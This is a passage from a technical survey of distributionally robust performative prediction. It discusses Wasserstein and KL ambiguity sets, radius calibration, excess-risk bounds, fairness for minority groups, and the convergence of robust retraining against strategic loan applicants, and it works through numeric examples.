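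The main obstacle to applying this method to strategic data is that Chen and colleagues assume independent observations from one fixed distribution. Their downhill step keeps the data fixed while the decision changes. If agents respond to the classifier, the centre of the ball would mix their reactions to many earlier classifiers, and the step would ignore how the next classifier changes their behaviour. The same omission led repeated retraining to the worst available classifier in the small example with $\zeta = 0.75$.

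## Which shifts the worst-case set covers and how large to make it

The solvers for the min-max problem take the radius $\delta$ as given, so someone has to choose it. The guarantee no longer holds if $\delta$ is too small, but if it is too large, the learner gives everyone the same score, as it did for the agents at $1$ and $-1$ once $\delta$ reached $0.5$.

The worst-case loss of the deployed classifier bounds its true loss as long as the ambiguity set for that classifier contains the true distribution. The predictions for other classifiers can be badly wrong without affecting this bound.

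### Errors in the response strength

Suppose the learner assumes a response strength of $\zeta$, but the true one is $\zeta + \Delta$. Under quadratic costs, a manipulating agent then submits $x + (\zeta+\Delta)\theta$ instead of $x + \zeta\theta$, which is $|\Delta|\,\|\theta\|$ away from the prediction. If a share $\pi$ of the agents responds, the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and the true distribution is

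$$\pi\,|\Delta|\,\|\theta\|.$$

No rearrangement moves the mass a shorter average distance, because every rearrangement must shift the mean of the features by $\pi\Delta\theta$. The set therefore contains the true distribution exactly when $|\Delta| \le \delta/(\pi\|\theta\|)$. With half of the agents responding, $\|\theta\| = 2$ and $\delta = 0.4$, it covers errors in $\zeta$ of up to $0.4$. If agents can manipulate only some features, only the weights on those features count towards $\|\theta\|$.

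When the errors differ between agents, their average size matters. If one agent in a hundred has a response strength that is 10 higher than assumed and the others behave as predicted, the distance at $\|\theta\| = 2$ is $0.2$, half of the budget. The set also covers some failures of the assumption that positive agents are honest, since their unexpected moves use up the budget in the same way. (These moves are harmless anyway, because a higher score lowers a positive agent's loss.)

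The guarantee weakens gradually once the true distribution leaves the set. The logistic loss rises by at most $\|\theta\|$ per unit of distance, so if the error in $\zeta$ is $0.5$ in the example, the true distribution lies $0.1$ outside the set and the true loss exceeds the worst-case loss by at most $0.2$. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for fixed distributions. The bound includes the steepness of the loss times the distance from the new distribution to the ball, which shrinks as the radius grows, and a penalty for robustness, which grows with the radius.

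A fixed radius covers a smaller range of response strengths when the weights are larger. At $\|\theta\| = 10$, the same $\delta = 0.4$ covers errors of only $0.08$. To cover errors up to some $\Delta_{\max}$ at every classifier, the radius has to be $\pi\Delta_{\max}\|\theta\|$. When the worst case leaves labels unchanged, it adds $\delta\|\theta\|$ to the predicted loss, so with this radius it adds $\pi\Delta_{\max}\|\theta\|^2$, the common squared penalty, which a fixed radius does not produce.

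*Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) treats both fixed radii and radii that depend on the decision. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* gets a similar effect by penalizing the adversary by $\lambda$ times the squared distance instead of limiting the distance. The adversary moves a point until the penalty for moving it further would outweigh the added loss. If the slope of the loss with respect to the score is $m$, the point moves roughly $m\|\theta\|/(2\lambda)$, which grows with the weights even if $\lambda$ is constant.

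### Where to centre the set

Centring the set on the predicted responses instead of the unaltered data allows a smaller radius. With half the agents responding and $\|\theta\| = 2$, a learner that assumes $\zeta = 1$ and allows for errors of $0.4$ needs a radius of $0.4$ around the predicted responses, compared with $1.4$ around the unaltered data.

Modelling the response adds little when the predicted response is small compared with the radius. The experiments of Maheshwari and colleagues use $\zeta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.4$. If half of the agents respond and the weights on the manipulable features have length 2, the predicted response moves the data by $0.05$, an eighth of the radius. Their set then covers true response strengths up to $0.45$, compared with $0.4$ for a set around the unaltered data. These experiments are therefore a weak test of whether the learner should model the response.

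Centring the set on a bad prediction can be worse than centring it on the observed data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) shows that the usual guarantee holds for a set centred on any predicted distribution, provided the radius is large enough to reach the true distribution with the desired probability. If the prediction is always at least as close to the truth as the observed data, it gives at least as much coverage at the same radius. For quadratic costs, the predicted responses are closer than the unaltered data whenever the assumed $\zeta$ is less than twice the true one. A learner that overestimates the response more than twofold would do better to centre the set on the unaltered data.

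The radius has to cover the sum of the errors from different sources. Guo separates the error of the predictive model from the error of representing that model by finitely many points. In the example above, misjudging the strategic response can add an error of up to $0.4$, and at that size it leaves no room in the radius for sampling error or drift over time.

The adversary cannot turn negative labels into positive ones, so no distribution in Maheshwari and colleagues' set has a larger share of positive agents than the sample. If 50 per cent of the sample repaid but 51 per cent of the population would, the set excludes the true distribution at any radius. Sampling alone makes the sample's share too low about half the time. The bound may still hold if no negative agent lies deep inside the rejected region, but it no longer follows from coverage alone.

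### Smaller weights and the incentive to manipulate

When agents value the score itself, smaller weights also give them less reason to manipulate. If manipulation costs are quadratic, halving all the weights halves the differences between the honest scores but cuts the score gained by manipulation to a quarter.

In the example with agents at $1$ and $-1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, the ordinary learner chose $\theta \approx 5.32$ and the robust learner with $\delta = 0.2$ chose $\theta \approx 1.28$. The negative agent moves by $0.53$ under the ordinary learner and by $0.13$ under the robust one, and its manipulation cost falls from about $1.4$ to $0.08$. The norm penalty therefore reduces manipulation as well as the damage from misjudging it.

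None of this holds when agents care only about passing a threshold. In *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023), an agent's payoff is the decision, $+1$ or $-1$, minus a quadratic cost of moving. Take one feature and the rule "accept if $x \ge 3$". The learner can write this rule with a weight of 1 and an intercept of $-3$, or with a weight of $0.1$ and an intercept of $-0.3$. If the cost is the squared distance moved, an applicant at $x = 2$ incurs a cost of 1 to reach the threshold and gains 2 either way. Shrinking the weight and intercept by the same factor changes the logistic loss but no decisions or responses. A norm penalty can therefore affect behaviour only if it moves the boundary.

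When a lender makes yes-or-no decisions, no agent will pay more than 2 to change its data, so none moves farther than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If half of the agents may respond, a radius of $0.71$ around the unaltered data covers all such gaming, however large the weights are. A fixed radius therefore suits this lender, while a radius proportional to $\|\theta\|$ suits one that sets the interest rate by the score.

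### Kullback–Leibler balls around a distribution map

Xue and Sun start from the predicted distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ and consider every other map that stays close to it in KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{U} = \big\{\tilde{\mathcal{D}} :\ D\big(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)\big) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } \theta\big\}.$$

The limit applies to each classifier $\theta$ separately, so the worst map assigns each classifier its worst distribution. The problem therefore has the same form as the combined objective, with KL divergence in place of the Wasserstein distance.

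A price again replaces the budget. Suppose the adversary pays $\mu$ per unit of divergence. Its best choice is to multiply the probability of each data point by a factor proportional to $e^{\ell(z;\theta)/\mu}$, which makes points with high losses more common. This is called exponential tilting. Minimising over the price gives the worst-case risk as a problem in one variable:

$$\inf_{\mu \ge 0}\ \Big\{\mu \log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[e^{\ell(z;\theta)/\mu}\big] + \mu\delta\Big\}.$$

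For example, suppose half of the applicants cause a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 0. With $\delta \approx 0.082$, the optimal $\mu$ is about $1.18$. The tilting factor $e^{1/\mu}$ is then $7/3$, so the adversary raises the share of applicants who cause a loss of 1 from 50 to 70 per cent, and the worst-case loss is $0.7$.

Xue and Sun's algorithm alternates between optimising $\theta$ and $\mu$. For fixed $\mu$, it minimises the expected value of $e^{\ell/\mu}$ over $\theta$. This is an ordinary performative risk problem with a different loss, so any existing performative risk solver works. For fixed $\theta$, it finds the best $\mu$ by a one-dimensional search. A simpler version fixes the tilt $1/\mu$ in advance and optimises only $\theta$. A larger tilt corresponds to a larger radius.

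The KL version fits well with the cost assumptions of Dong and colleagues. If the loss is convex in $\theta$ after the agents respond, the objective is jointly convex in $\theta$ and $\mu$. The KL version needs no special rule about negative labels, because the adversary only reweights the data points. Xue and Sun also extend the method to other divergences that compare probabilities point by point.

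### Bounds on the excess risk

Xue and Sun compare the two approaches by their excess risk, the true performative risk of the deployed classifier minus that of the true performative optimum $\theta^*$. For the ordinary optimum, which trusts the predicted map, their bound is

$$\sqrt{2}\,B\,\sup_{\theta}\sqrt{D\big(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{true}}(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)\big)}.$$

The proof bounds the ordinary optimum's excess risk by the sum of two prediction errors, one at that optimum and one at $\theta^*$. The bound holds because the ordinary optimum has the lowest predicted risk. The constant is correct for losses between $0$ and $B$. Xue and Sun allow losses between $-B$ and $B$, a range twice as wide, so the constant should be $2\sqrt{2}$.

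For the robust optimum, they assume that the set contains the true distribution at the deployed classifier and obtain the bound

$$\sqrt{\delta\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\ell(z;\theta^*)\big]}$$

plus terms that vanish faster than $\sqrt{\delta}$, with the variance taken under the predicted distribution. This needs two corrections. Widening a small KL ball from zero to $\delta$ raises the worst-case loss by about $\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}}$, so a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ is missing. The proof also treats the predicted risk at $\theta^*$ as if it were the true one. If the set contains the true distribution at $\theta^*$ as well, that difference adds at most another $\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}}$, and the corrected bound is $2\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}}$ plus smaller terms.

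Xue and Sun take it as an advantage that the robust bound depends on the loss at one classifier, whereas the ordinary bound involves the largest prediction error over all classifiers. But their own proof for the ordinary optimum needs the prediction errors at only two classifiers. If the KL ball covers the truth at both, the leading terms of the two bounds are

$$\sqrt{2\delta}\,\big(\mathrm{sd}_{\mathrm{ord}} + \mathrm{sd}_{*}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad 2\sqrt{2\delta}\ \mathrm{sd}_{*},$$

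where $\mathrm{sd}_{\mathrm{ord}}$ and $\mathrm{sd}_{*}$ are the standard deviations of the loss at the ordinary optimum and at $\theta^*$. The robust bound is smaller only if losses vary less at the true optimum than at the ordinary one. That is plausible when the ordinary optimum has large weights, but nothing guarantees it.

If the true distribution lies outside the set, a further term grows with its divergence from the nearest distribution inside. Relying on a wrong model can still be the best option when data is scarce. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) reports a result by Lin and Zrnic that splits the excess risk of a learner that does this into a misspecification error, which no amount of data removes, and a statistical error, which falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$ up to logarithmic factors. A model-free method avoids the misspecification error but may need far more data.

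### A toy problem

In Xue and Sun's toy problem, $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, the loss is $\theta z$, and the predicted distribution of $z$ is normal with mean $a_1\theta + a_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The predicted risk is $a_1\theta^2 + a_0\theta$. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by $c$ produces a KL divergence of $c^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so a radius of $\delta$ allows the adversary to shift it by $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$, and the worst-case risk is

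$$a_1\theta^2 + a_0\theta + \sigma\sqrt{2\delta}\,|\theta|.$$

With $a_0 = a_1 = \sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the adversary can shift the mean by 1. The ordinary optimum, which minimises $\theta^2 + \theta$, is $-0.5$. Its predicted risk is $-0.25$ and its worst-case risk is $0.25$. The robust optimum, which minimises $\theta^2 + \theta + |\theta|$, is $0$, where the risk is zero whatever the distribution. Choosing the robust optimum lowers the worst-case risk by $0.25$ but raises the actual risk by the same amount if the prediction was right.

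In this problem, the two amounts both equal $\delta\sigma^2/(2a_1)$ if the ordinary optimum lies within the permitted range and $\delta \le a_0^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Xue and Sun give this formula for the worst-case gap and conclude that the gap becomes arbitrarily large as $a_1$ approaches zero. But the unconstrained minimum, $-a_0/(2a_1)$, lies between $-1$ and $1$ only if $a_0 \le 2a_1$. For smaller $a_1$, the ordinary optimum stays at $-1$ and the formula no longer applies. With $a_1 = 0.1$ and the other values unchanged, the formula gives a gap of $2.5$. The ordinary choice $\theta = -1$ has a worst-case risk of $0.1 - 1 + 1 = 0.1$, and the robust choice has a risk of zero. The true gap is therefore $0.1$, and it shrinks to zero as $a_1$ does.

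### Manipulation that produces new values

With several features, the KL penalty in the toy problem becomes $\sqrt{2\delta\,\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data. The KL ball therefore allows large shifts in features that vary a lot and small shifts in features that hardly vary. This is often backwards for gaming, because a value that few people naturally have can still be easy to fake.

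Suppose everyone responds through one normally distributed feature with a weight of 2, and the learner misjudges $\zeta$ by $0.4$. The Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions is then $0.8$, whatever the feature's standard deviation. The KL divergence between them is $0.32$ if the standard deviation is 1, but 32 if it is $0.1$.

If the centre is a finite sample of predicted responses, even a tiny error in $\zeta$ produces values outside the sample, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Xue and Sun avoid this in their calibration by treating the features as normally distributed, a method they call inexact. A Wasserstein ball needs no such assumption. Jia and colleagues point out that their type of ambiguity set, which includes Wasserstein sets, can contain continuous distributions even though the centre is discrete.

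Smoothing the predicted distribution does not keep the KL divergence finite if agents bunch at a threshold. In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's model, agents move exactly onto the decision boundary. A smooth distribution gives the boundary zero probability, so any such bunching makes the divergence infinite. A model that predicts bunching but overestimates how far people will move predicts an empty band just below the threshold, and the divergence is again infinite if some real applicants remain there. The Wasserstein distance is small in both cases if people move only a little.

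### Subgroups that respond differently

KL sets are better suited to changes in who applies. If a minority makes up a share $s$ of the population, its distribution has a KL divergence of at most $-\log s$ from the whole population's, however its members behave. For a minority of 20 per cent, a radius of $1.61$ is always enough to cover its distribution if the predicted map is right for the population as a whole.

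Xue and Sun tested this on synthetic data with ten features, five of which agents could manipulate. The majority group made up 80 per cent of the population, and no linear classifier could serve both groups well. The learner was given the exact response strength but no group labels, and it trained on 12,500 people. The ordinary optimum had the lowest risk for the population but the largest gap between the groups. As the tilt increased, the gap narrowed and the population risk rose.

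Xue and Sun chose the tilt using 125 further people whose group they knew. They looked for the tilt with the lowest population risk that kept the minority's risk at most 25 per cent above the majority's, a criterion adapted from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. The tilt they chose came reasonably close to meeting this criterion.

The method works here because it gives more weight to people with high losses, and many of them in this population belong to the minority. A radius of $1.61$ also protects every other fifth of the population, including the fifth with the highest losses. In real data, that highest-loss group may be people with wrong labels or unpredictable incomes, and the learner would then give up accuracy for cases it cannot get right. Xue and Sun warn that a radius chosen this way could be conservative.

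### Choosing the radius

Statistical theory gives a radius that covers sampling error with a chosen probability. For $m$-dimensional data with $m > 2$ and sufficiently light tails, this radius shrinks like $n^{-1/m}$, so with ten dimensions a sample of a million needs about half the radius of a sample of a thousand. Guo calls this rate pessimistic in high dimensions and notes that the radius depends on constants of the unknown distribution but not on the observed data. Li and colleagues avoid the slow rate by bounding the error in the expected losses, which falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, instead of requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. Neither result determines how large a radius the misjudged response needs, because that error does not shrink as the sample grows.

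To handle misspecification, Xue and Sun propose that the learner list the distribution maps it considers plausible and choose the smallest radius that covers all the distributions these maps produce for the classifier trained with that radius. Using that classifier matters because a larger radius leads to smaller weights, which bring the plausible distributions closer together.

The same idea works for Wasserstein sets. Suppose the agents are again at $1$ and $-1$, the assumed $\zeta$ is $0.1$, and the learner wants to cover strengths up to $0.5$. At the ordinary classifier, $\theta \approx 5.32$, this requires a radius of $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 5.32 \approx 1.06$. Training with that radius gives $\theta = 0$, which is useless. But training with a radius of about $0.23$ gives $\theta \approx 1.13$, and at that classifier the radius is just large enough to cover strengths up to $0.5$. Because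 the required radius depends on the classifier, the learner has to search for the two together, for example by bisection.

If the learner has data from the environment in which it will deploy the classifier, it can compare several radii directly, as Xue and Sun did with their 125 people. Guo uses split-conformal calibration, which sets the radius from past prediction errors on cases held out from training. For strategic data, each case would be a deployment, and its error would be the distance between the predicted and observed distributions. With 19 past deployments, the largest error gives a radius that covers the next deployment with 95 per cent probability. With fewer than 19, the method cannot guarantee that level without further assumptions. The method also assumes that the deployments are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. This is doubtful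 if the learner keeps changing the classifier and agents keep learning about it.

### The cost of caution

Xue and Sun argue that robust training does no harm when the misspecification is small, because the two excess risks are then comparable. This holds only if the radius is also small. In their toy problem with a radius of $\delta = 0.5$, the robust learner gives up all of the available gain when the prediction is right. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* concludes from their work that the robust objective can ensure a low true risk even when the misspecification is large. In the toy problem at this radius, the objective guarantees a risk of zero, which the learner could get without any data by choosing $\theta = 0$.

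Part of the excess caution comes from covering errors that nobody expects. In the experiments of Maheshwari and colleagues, changing a label uses up $2\kappa = 1$ per unit of mass, so a radius of $\delta = 0.4$ admits distributions in which 40 per cent of all agents have changed labels. About half of the labels are positive, so this is enough to turn roughly four in five of them negative. The same radius covers a much more modest error of $0.4$ in $\zeta$ at $\|\theta\| = 2$. A larger $\kappa$ would rule out most of these label changes without reducing the protection against misjudged responses. With $\kappa = 5$, the adversary could change only 4 per cent of the labels.

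Even without label changes, the ball covers far more than errors in $\zeta$. The classifier $\theta \approx 1.13$ from the calibration above has a worst-case loss of $0.55$, but if the true $\zeta$ is $0.5$, its loss is only $0.38$. A learner that simply planned for the largest plausible strength would choose $\theta \approx 1.47$ and do better at both ends of the range:

| Classifier | Loss if $\zeta = 0.1$ | Loss if $\zeta = 0.5$ |
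|---|---|---|
| Robust, $\theta \approx 1.13$ | 0.296 | 0.379 |
| Planned for $\zeta = 0.5$, $\theta \approx 1.47$ | 0.229 | 0.362 |

If only the response strength is uncertain, the worst-case set should therefore cover a range of response strengths. The Wasserstein ball is worth using when the direction of the error is also unknown, for example because agents may manipulate features in proportions that the model does not predict.

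Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing Wasserstein robustness with robust satisficing, a method in which the user sets an acceptable loss $\tau$ instead of a radius. It chooses the decision whose expected loss rises above $\tau$ most slowly per unit of Wasserstein distance as the distribution shifts. Their bounds are better for the Wasserstein ball when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, and can be better for robust satisficing when the direction is known and the learner has greatly underestimated the size. A misjudged $\zeta$ belongs to the second case because agents still move along $\theta$, although Li and colleagues do not consider distributions that depend on the decision.

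With the logistic loss, and when label changes do not make the worst case worse, robust satisficing chooses the smallest weights whose predicted loss does not exceed $\tau$. In the example, $\tau = 0.296$ gives $\theta \approx 1.13$, as $\delta \approx 0.23$ did. So the two methods can produce the same classifiers, and the practical difference is which number the user supplies. A lender may find it easier to say what loss it can accept than how far its applicants' data might be from the prediction.

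Better calibration does not remove the trade-off. Guo tested learned centres and calibrated radii on inventory and portfolio problems, including some with real financial data. They could make the guarantees more reliable, but did not consistently give smaller radii or better decisions. However, caution can reduce losses over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) treats agents' future costs as uncertain. In tests based on university admissions data, its classifier was slightly less accurate at first but led to substantially lower overall loss and less manipulation.

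### Manipulation and real improvement

In all of these calculations, the agent's true label stays the same when its features change. But an applicant who pays off a debt permanently, rather than for a week, may become more likely to repay. Horowitz and Rosenfeld study this case by dividing the observed features into causal ones, which affect the outcome, and correlative ones, which help to predict it only because they are related to unobserved causes.

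If the classifier uses only correlative features, the problem is ordinary strategic classification, and manipulation changes how likely each label is for a given set of features. If it uses only causal features, and these are independent of the unobserved causes, the classifier changes how common each set of features is, but people with given features are as likely to repay as before. In general the learner faces a mixture of these shifts. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method therefore estimates how both features and outcomes will change, and improves these estimates with data from each deployment.

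The set of Maheshwari and colleagues cannot represent real improvement at any radius, because improvement turns negative labels into positive ones, the one label change they forbid. Whether the bound still holds depends on the classifier's decision. If an improved applicant scores $1$, the lender accepts a good borrower instead of a bad one, and the logistic loss falls from $1.31$ to $0.31$. If the improved applicant still scores $-2$, the lender wrongly rejects a good borrower, and the loss rises from $0.13$ to $2.13$. Enough such rejections could push the true loss above the computed worst case.

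In this setting, the norm penalty can also reduce the improvement that the classifier encourages. If a feature is causal, halving its weight halves that improvement. A learner can treat features differently by changing the distance that defines the ball. If moving a feature uses twice as much of the budget, its weight counts half as much in the penalty. This makes sense for features that are hard to fake, such as completed loan repayments, but also reduces the protection against errors in predicting them.

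Another option is to use only causal features. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds that classifiers based on them stay robust when agents respond, while classifiers that rely on spurious features can have arbitrarily large errors, even if their training data already contained some strategic behaviour. But correlative features can carry information about causes the learner does not observe, so leaving them out may reduce accuracy when few people manipulate them.

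Accuracy and improvement are also separate aims. A lender that rejects exactly the applicants who would default is perfectly accurate, even if none of them ever becomes able to repay. Horowitz and Rosenfeld optimise accuracy alone and stress that the best classifier for one aim need not be the best for the other. The worst-case objective, too, measures only how well the classifier predicts the labels, so a larger radius does not encourage improvement and may discourage it by shrinking the weights.

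## Retraining against the worst case until the model stops changing

To find the robust optimum, a learner has to predict how agents would respond to classifiers it has never deployed. Retraining avoids this by fitting each new classifier to the data the last one produced. If the classifiers stop changing, the learner has reached a stable point. The robust version fits each new classifier to the worst distribution near the latest data.

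Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of performative prediction in 2020 and analysed non-robust retraining. Chen and Hanasusanto (2026) write in *Online Performative Decision Making* that much of the later literature also studies retraining and its convergence.

### When retraining converges

As before, $\zeta$ is the greatest distance the data distribution moves per unit change in the classifier, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss in $\theta$, and $\beta$ bounds how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data moves. Papers on retraining call $\zeta$ the sensitivity and write it as $\varepsilon$.

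If the learner changes the deployed classifier by a distance $h$, the data moves by at most $\zeta h$. The gradient of the average loss at the previous solution then changes by at most $\beta\zeta h$. Since the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the new solution lies within $\zeta\beta h/\gamma$ of the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues' condition is that this factor is below 1:

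$$\frac{\zeta\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Retraining then converges to the same stable point from any start, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most this factor.

For example, suppose an analyst publishes a forecast $\theta$ of some quantity, and people's reactions make the quantity average $1 + 0.5\,\theta$. With the loss $(z-\theta)^2/2$, the best new forecast is the average of the latest data. Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the factor is $0.5$. Starting from 0, the analyst publishes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the forecasts converge to 2, which is correct on average. The performative risk is $(1 - 0.5\,\theta)^2/2$ plus a constant, so 2 is also the performative optimum.

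If people react more strongly, so that the quantity averages $1 + 1.5\,\theta$, the only forecast that equals the average it produces is $-2$. This is again the optimum, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5 and 4.75, which are further from it each time.

A similar argument limits the distance $h$ between the stable point and the optimum. On the data at the stable point, switching to the optimum would raise the average loss by at least $\gamma h^2/2$. The optimum does at least as well on its own data, so the change in the data must make up the difference. But the data moves by at most $\zeta h$, and if the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement, this is worth at most $L\zeta h$. Therefore

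$$h \le \frac{2\zeta L}{\gamma},$$

and the difference in risk is at most $2\zeta^2L^2/\gamma$.

These bounds can be too loose to rule out a bad classifier. In the small example with $\zeta = 0.75$ and weights between $-1$ and $1$, retraining converges to the worst classifier available. Since $\gamma$ and $L$ are both 1, the bound allows a distance of $1.5$, and the actual distance is 1.

### Fixing the ambiguity set at the previous classifier

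Robust retraining replaces the average loss on the latest data with the worst-case loss around it:

$$\theta_{t+1} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\mathbb{P}\,:\,W(\mathbb{P},\,\hat{\mathcal{D}}_n(\theta_t)) \le \delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathbb{P}}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The centre depends on the deployed classifier $\theta_t$, so it stays fixed while the learner chooses $\theta$. A robust stable point is a classifier that this update leaves unchanged.

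The radius has to cover sampling error, drift, and the shift that the next deployment causes. It does not have to cover errors in a model of the agents, because the centre consists of observed responses. The shift from the next deployment is at most $\zeta\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|$, so it shrinks to zero as the classifiers converge. In the forecasting example, the first three updates move the average by $0.5$, $0.25$ and $0.125$, so a radius of $0.2$ covers the shift from the third update onward if there is no other error.

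### Squared loss and the 2-Wasserstein ball

Adding an ambiguity set does not always change what the learner deploys. With squared loss, an ordinary Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ is useless, because the adversary can move a share $s$ of the mass by $\delta/s$ and stay within the ball. This adds about $\delta^2/s$ to the average squared error, which grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. The usual choice is instead the 2-Wasserstein distance, the square root of the least average *squared* distance the mass must move.

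For the forecast, the worst-case mean squared error in a 2-Wasserstein ball is

$$\left(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,(z-\theta)^2} + \delta\right)^2,$$

with the expectation taken over the observed data. The square root is the 2-Wasserstein distance from the data to the single point $\theta$. No distribution in the ball can be more than $\delta$ further from that point, and the adversary reaches this limit by stretching the data away from $\theta$. Since the expression increases with the ordinary error, the same forecast minimises both. Every round therefore gives the same result as before, and the stable point is still 2. If the data has a standard deviation of 1 and $\delta = 0.5$, the worst-case error at the stable point is $2.25$ instead of 1. The analyst gets a more cautious estimate of the error but publishes the same forecast.

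Regression is different because the weight determines how much a change in the features matters. Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, and the true slope is $1 + 0.5\,\theta$, so it also rises with the deployed weight. Let $x$ and the noise be uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ordinary retraining again gives the weights 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, converging to 2.

Now let the adversary move the features within a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius $0.6$. Given a true slope of $m$, the square root of the worst-case error is

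$$\sqrt{(m-\theta)^2 + 1} + 0.6\,|\theta|,$$

which is smallest when the weight is $0.75$ below the true slope. Robust retraining from 0 gives $0.25$, $0.375$ and $0.4375$ and converges to $0.5$. Although robustness lowers the weight by only $0.75$ in any one round, the stable point falls by $1.5$, because a lower weight leads to a lower true slope in the next round.

The stable point and the optimum were both 2 without robustness, but they differ once robustness is added. The robust optimum is 0, where the worst-case squared error is 2, compared with about $2.4$ at the robust stable point. Reducing the weight by one unit widens the gap between the weight and the true slope by only half a unit, because the slope follows the weight. Retraining treats the slope as fixed, so it overestimates this increase as a whole unit.

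### Divergence balls

In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare and colleagues (2022) use balls based on f-divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence, to protect minorities that the model serves badly. Their update has the same form as the one above.

Xue and Sun describe the conditions for convergence as analogous to those for ordinary retraining, but Peet-Pare and colleagues impose them on the robust objective, which includes the adversary's choice. Given constants $\zeta$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for that objective, the contraction argument still works with the same factor $\zeta\beta/\gamma$. If the worst-case loss also changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in the data, the distance bound $2\zeta L/\gamma$ still holds.

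Jia and colleagues call the assumptions of smoothness and sensitivity unrealistic, and simple cases support them. Suppose half of the data is at $-1$ and half at $1$, and a KL radius of about $0.082$ lets the adversary change the shares to 70 and 30 per cent. The worst-case squared error is then

$$1 + \theta^2 + 0.8\,|\theta|.$$

The slope of the worst-case loss jumps from $-0.8$ to $0.8$ at $\theta = 0$, although the squared loss is smooth. Any positive radius produces such a jump, because the adversary shifts weight to the other group as soon as that group's loss becomes higher.

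The worst-case distribution can also be far more sensitive than the original one. If a new classifier attracts a high-loss group that is 1 per cent of the population, the same KL radius lets the adversary raise the group's share to about 7 per cent. The adversary can raise a share of 0.01 per cent to about 2 per cent. The worst case therefore moves many times further than the population when such a group first appears, and no finite sensitivity constant covers every such case.

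The assumptions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the forecasting example, if half the data lie one unit above the average and half lie one unit below, the average still minimises the worst-case error in each round. Retraining therefore still converges to 2, despite the jump in the slope.

### When robustness adds curvature

Jia and colleagues avoid conditions on the worst-case distributions by studying problems in which robustness amounts to a penalty:

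$$\max_{\mathbb{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathbb{P}}[\ell(z;\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}_n(\theta_t)}[\ell(z;\theta)] + r(\theta).$$

The penalty $r$ must be convex and must not depend on the data. Let $\nu$ be its least curvature. The loss is smooth and convex, and the distribution map has sensitivity $\zeta$. In their 2024 version, Jia and colleagues prove that each round then multiplies the error by at most

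$$\frac{\zeta\beta}{\gamma+\nu}.$$

When this is below 1, retraining converges to a unique robust stable point. This point is at most $2\zeta L/(\gamma+\nu)$ from the robust optimum, and its worst-case risk exceeds the optimum's by at most $2\zeta^2L^2/(\gamma+\nu)$. The proofs follow the arguments above, with the penalty's curvature added to that of the loss.

Extra curvature can make retraining converge in far fewer rounds. With a factor of $0.9$, their formula guarantees that an initial error of 2 falls to $0.01$ within 53 rounds. If robustness adds enough curvature to reduce the factor to $0.5$, the guarantee drops to 11 rounds. The logistic loss benefits in particular because it flattens out for confident scores, so its curvature has no positive lower bound when the weights are unbounded. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for this loss unless a penalty is added, and then it requires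 only that $\zeta\beta < \nu$.

The usual Wasserstein ball does not provide this benefit. Its penalty, $\delta\|\theta\|$, grows linearly with the norm of the weights, so $\nu = 0$ and the guaranteed rate is the same as without robustness.

To get a squared penalty, Jia and colleagues use a ball around a more general kind of data. They write the score as

$$\theta^\top A\,\theta + 2b^\top\theta + c,$$

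and let the adversary disturb $A$, $b$ and $c$ together. They put these into one matrix and measure a disturbance by the matrix's largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The worst disturbance of size $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to every diagonal entry, or subtracts it, which changes the score by $\delta(\|\theta\|^2+1)$. For the ordinary logistic loss, this becomes the penalty $\delta(\|\theta\|^2+1)$, with curvature $\nu = 2\delta$.

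A linear classifier has no quadratic term $A$ of its own, but when agents respond with quadratic costs, their scores contain one, $\zeta\|\theta\|^2$. Changing $A$ by $\delta$ in every direction has the same effect on a manipulating agent's score as misjudging $\zeta$ by $\delta$. The squared penalty, which protects against errors in $A$, therefore suits strategic data better than one would expect from its derivation.

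Jia and colleagues say that the robust formulation "accelerates the convergence of the algorithm", but faster convergence doesn't help if the resulting classifier is bad. In the small example with $\zeta = 0.75$, a penalty with curvature $0.25$ lowers the convergence factor from $0.75$ to $0.6$. The learner therefore reaches the worst classifier sooner, and that classifier is still the worst under the penalised objective.

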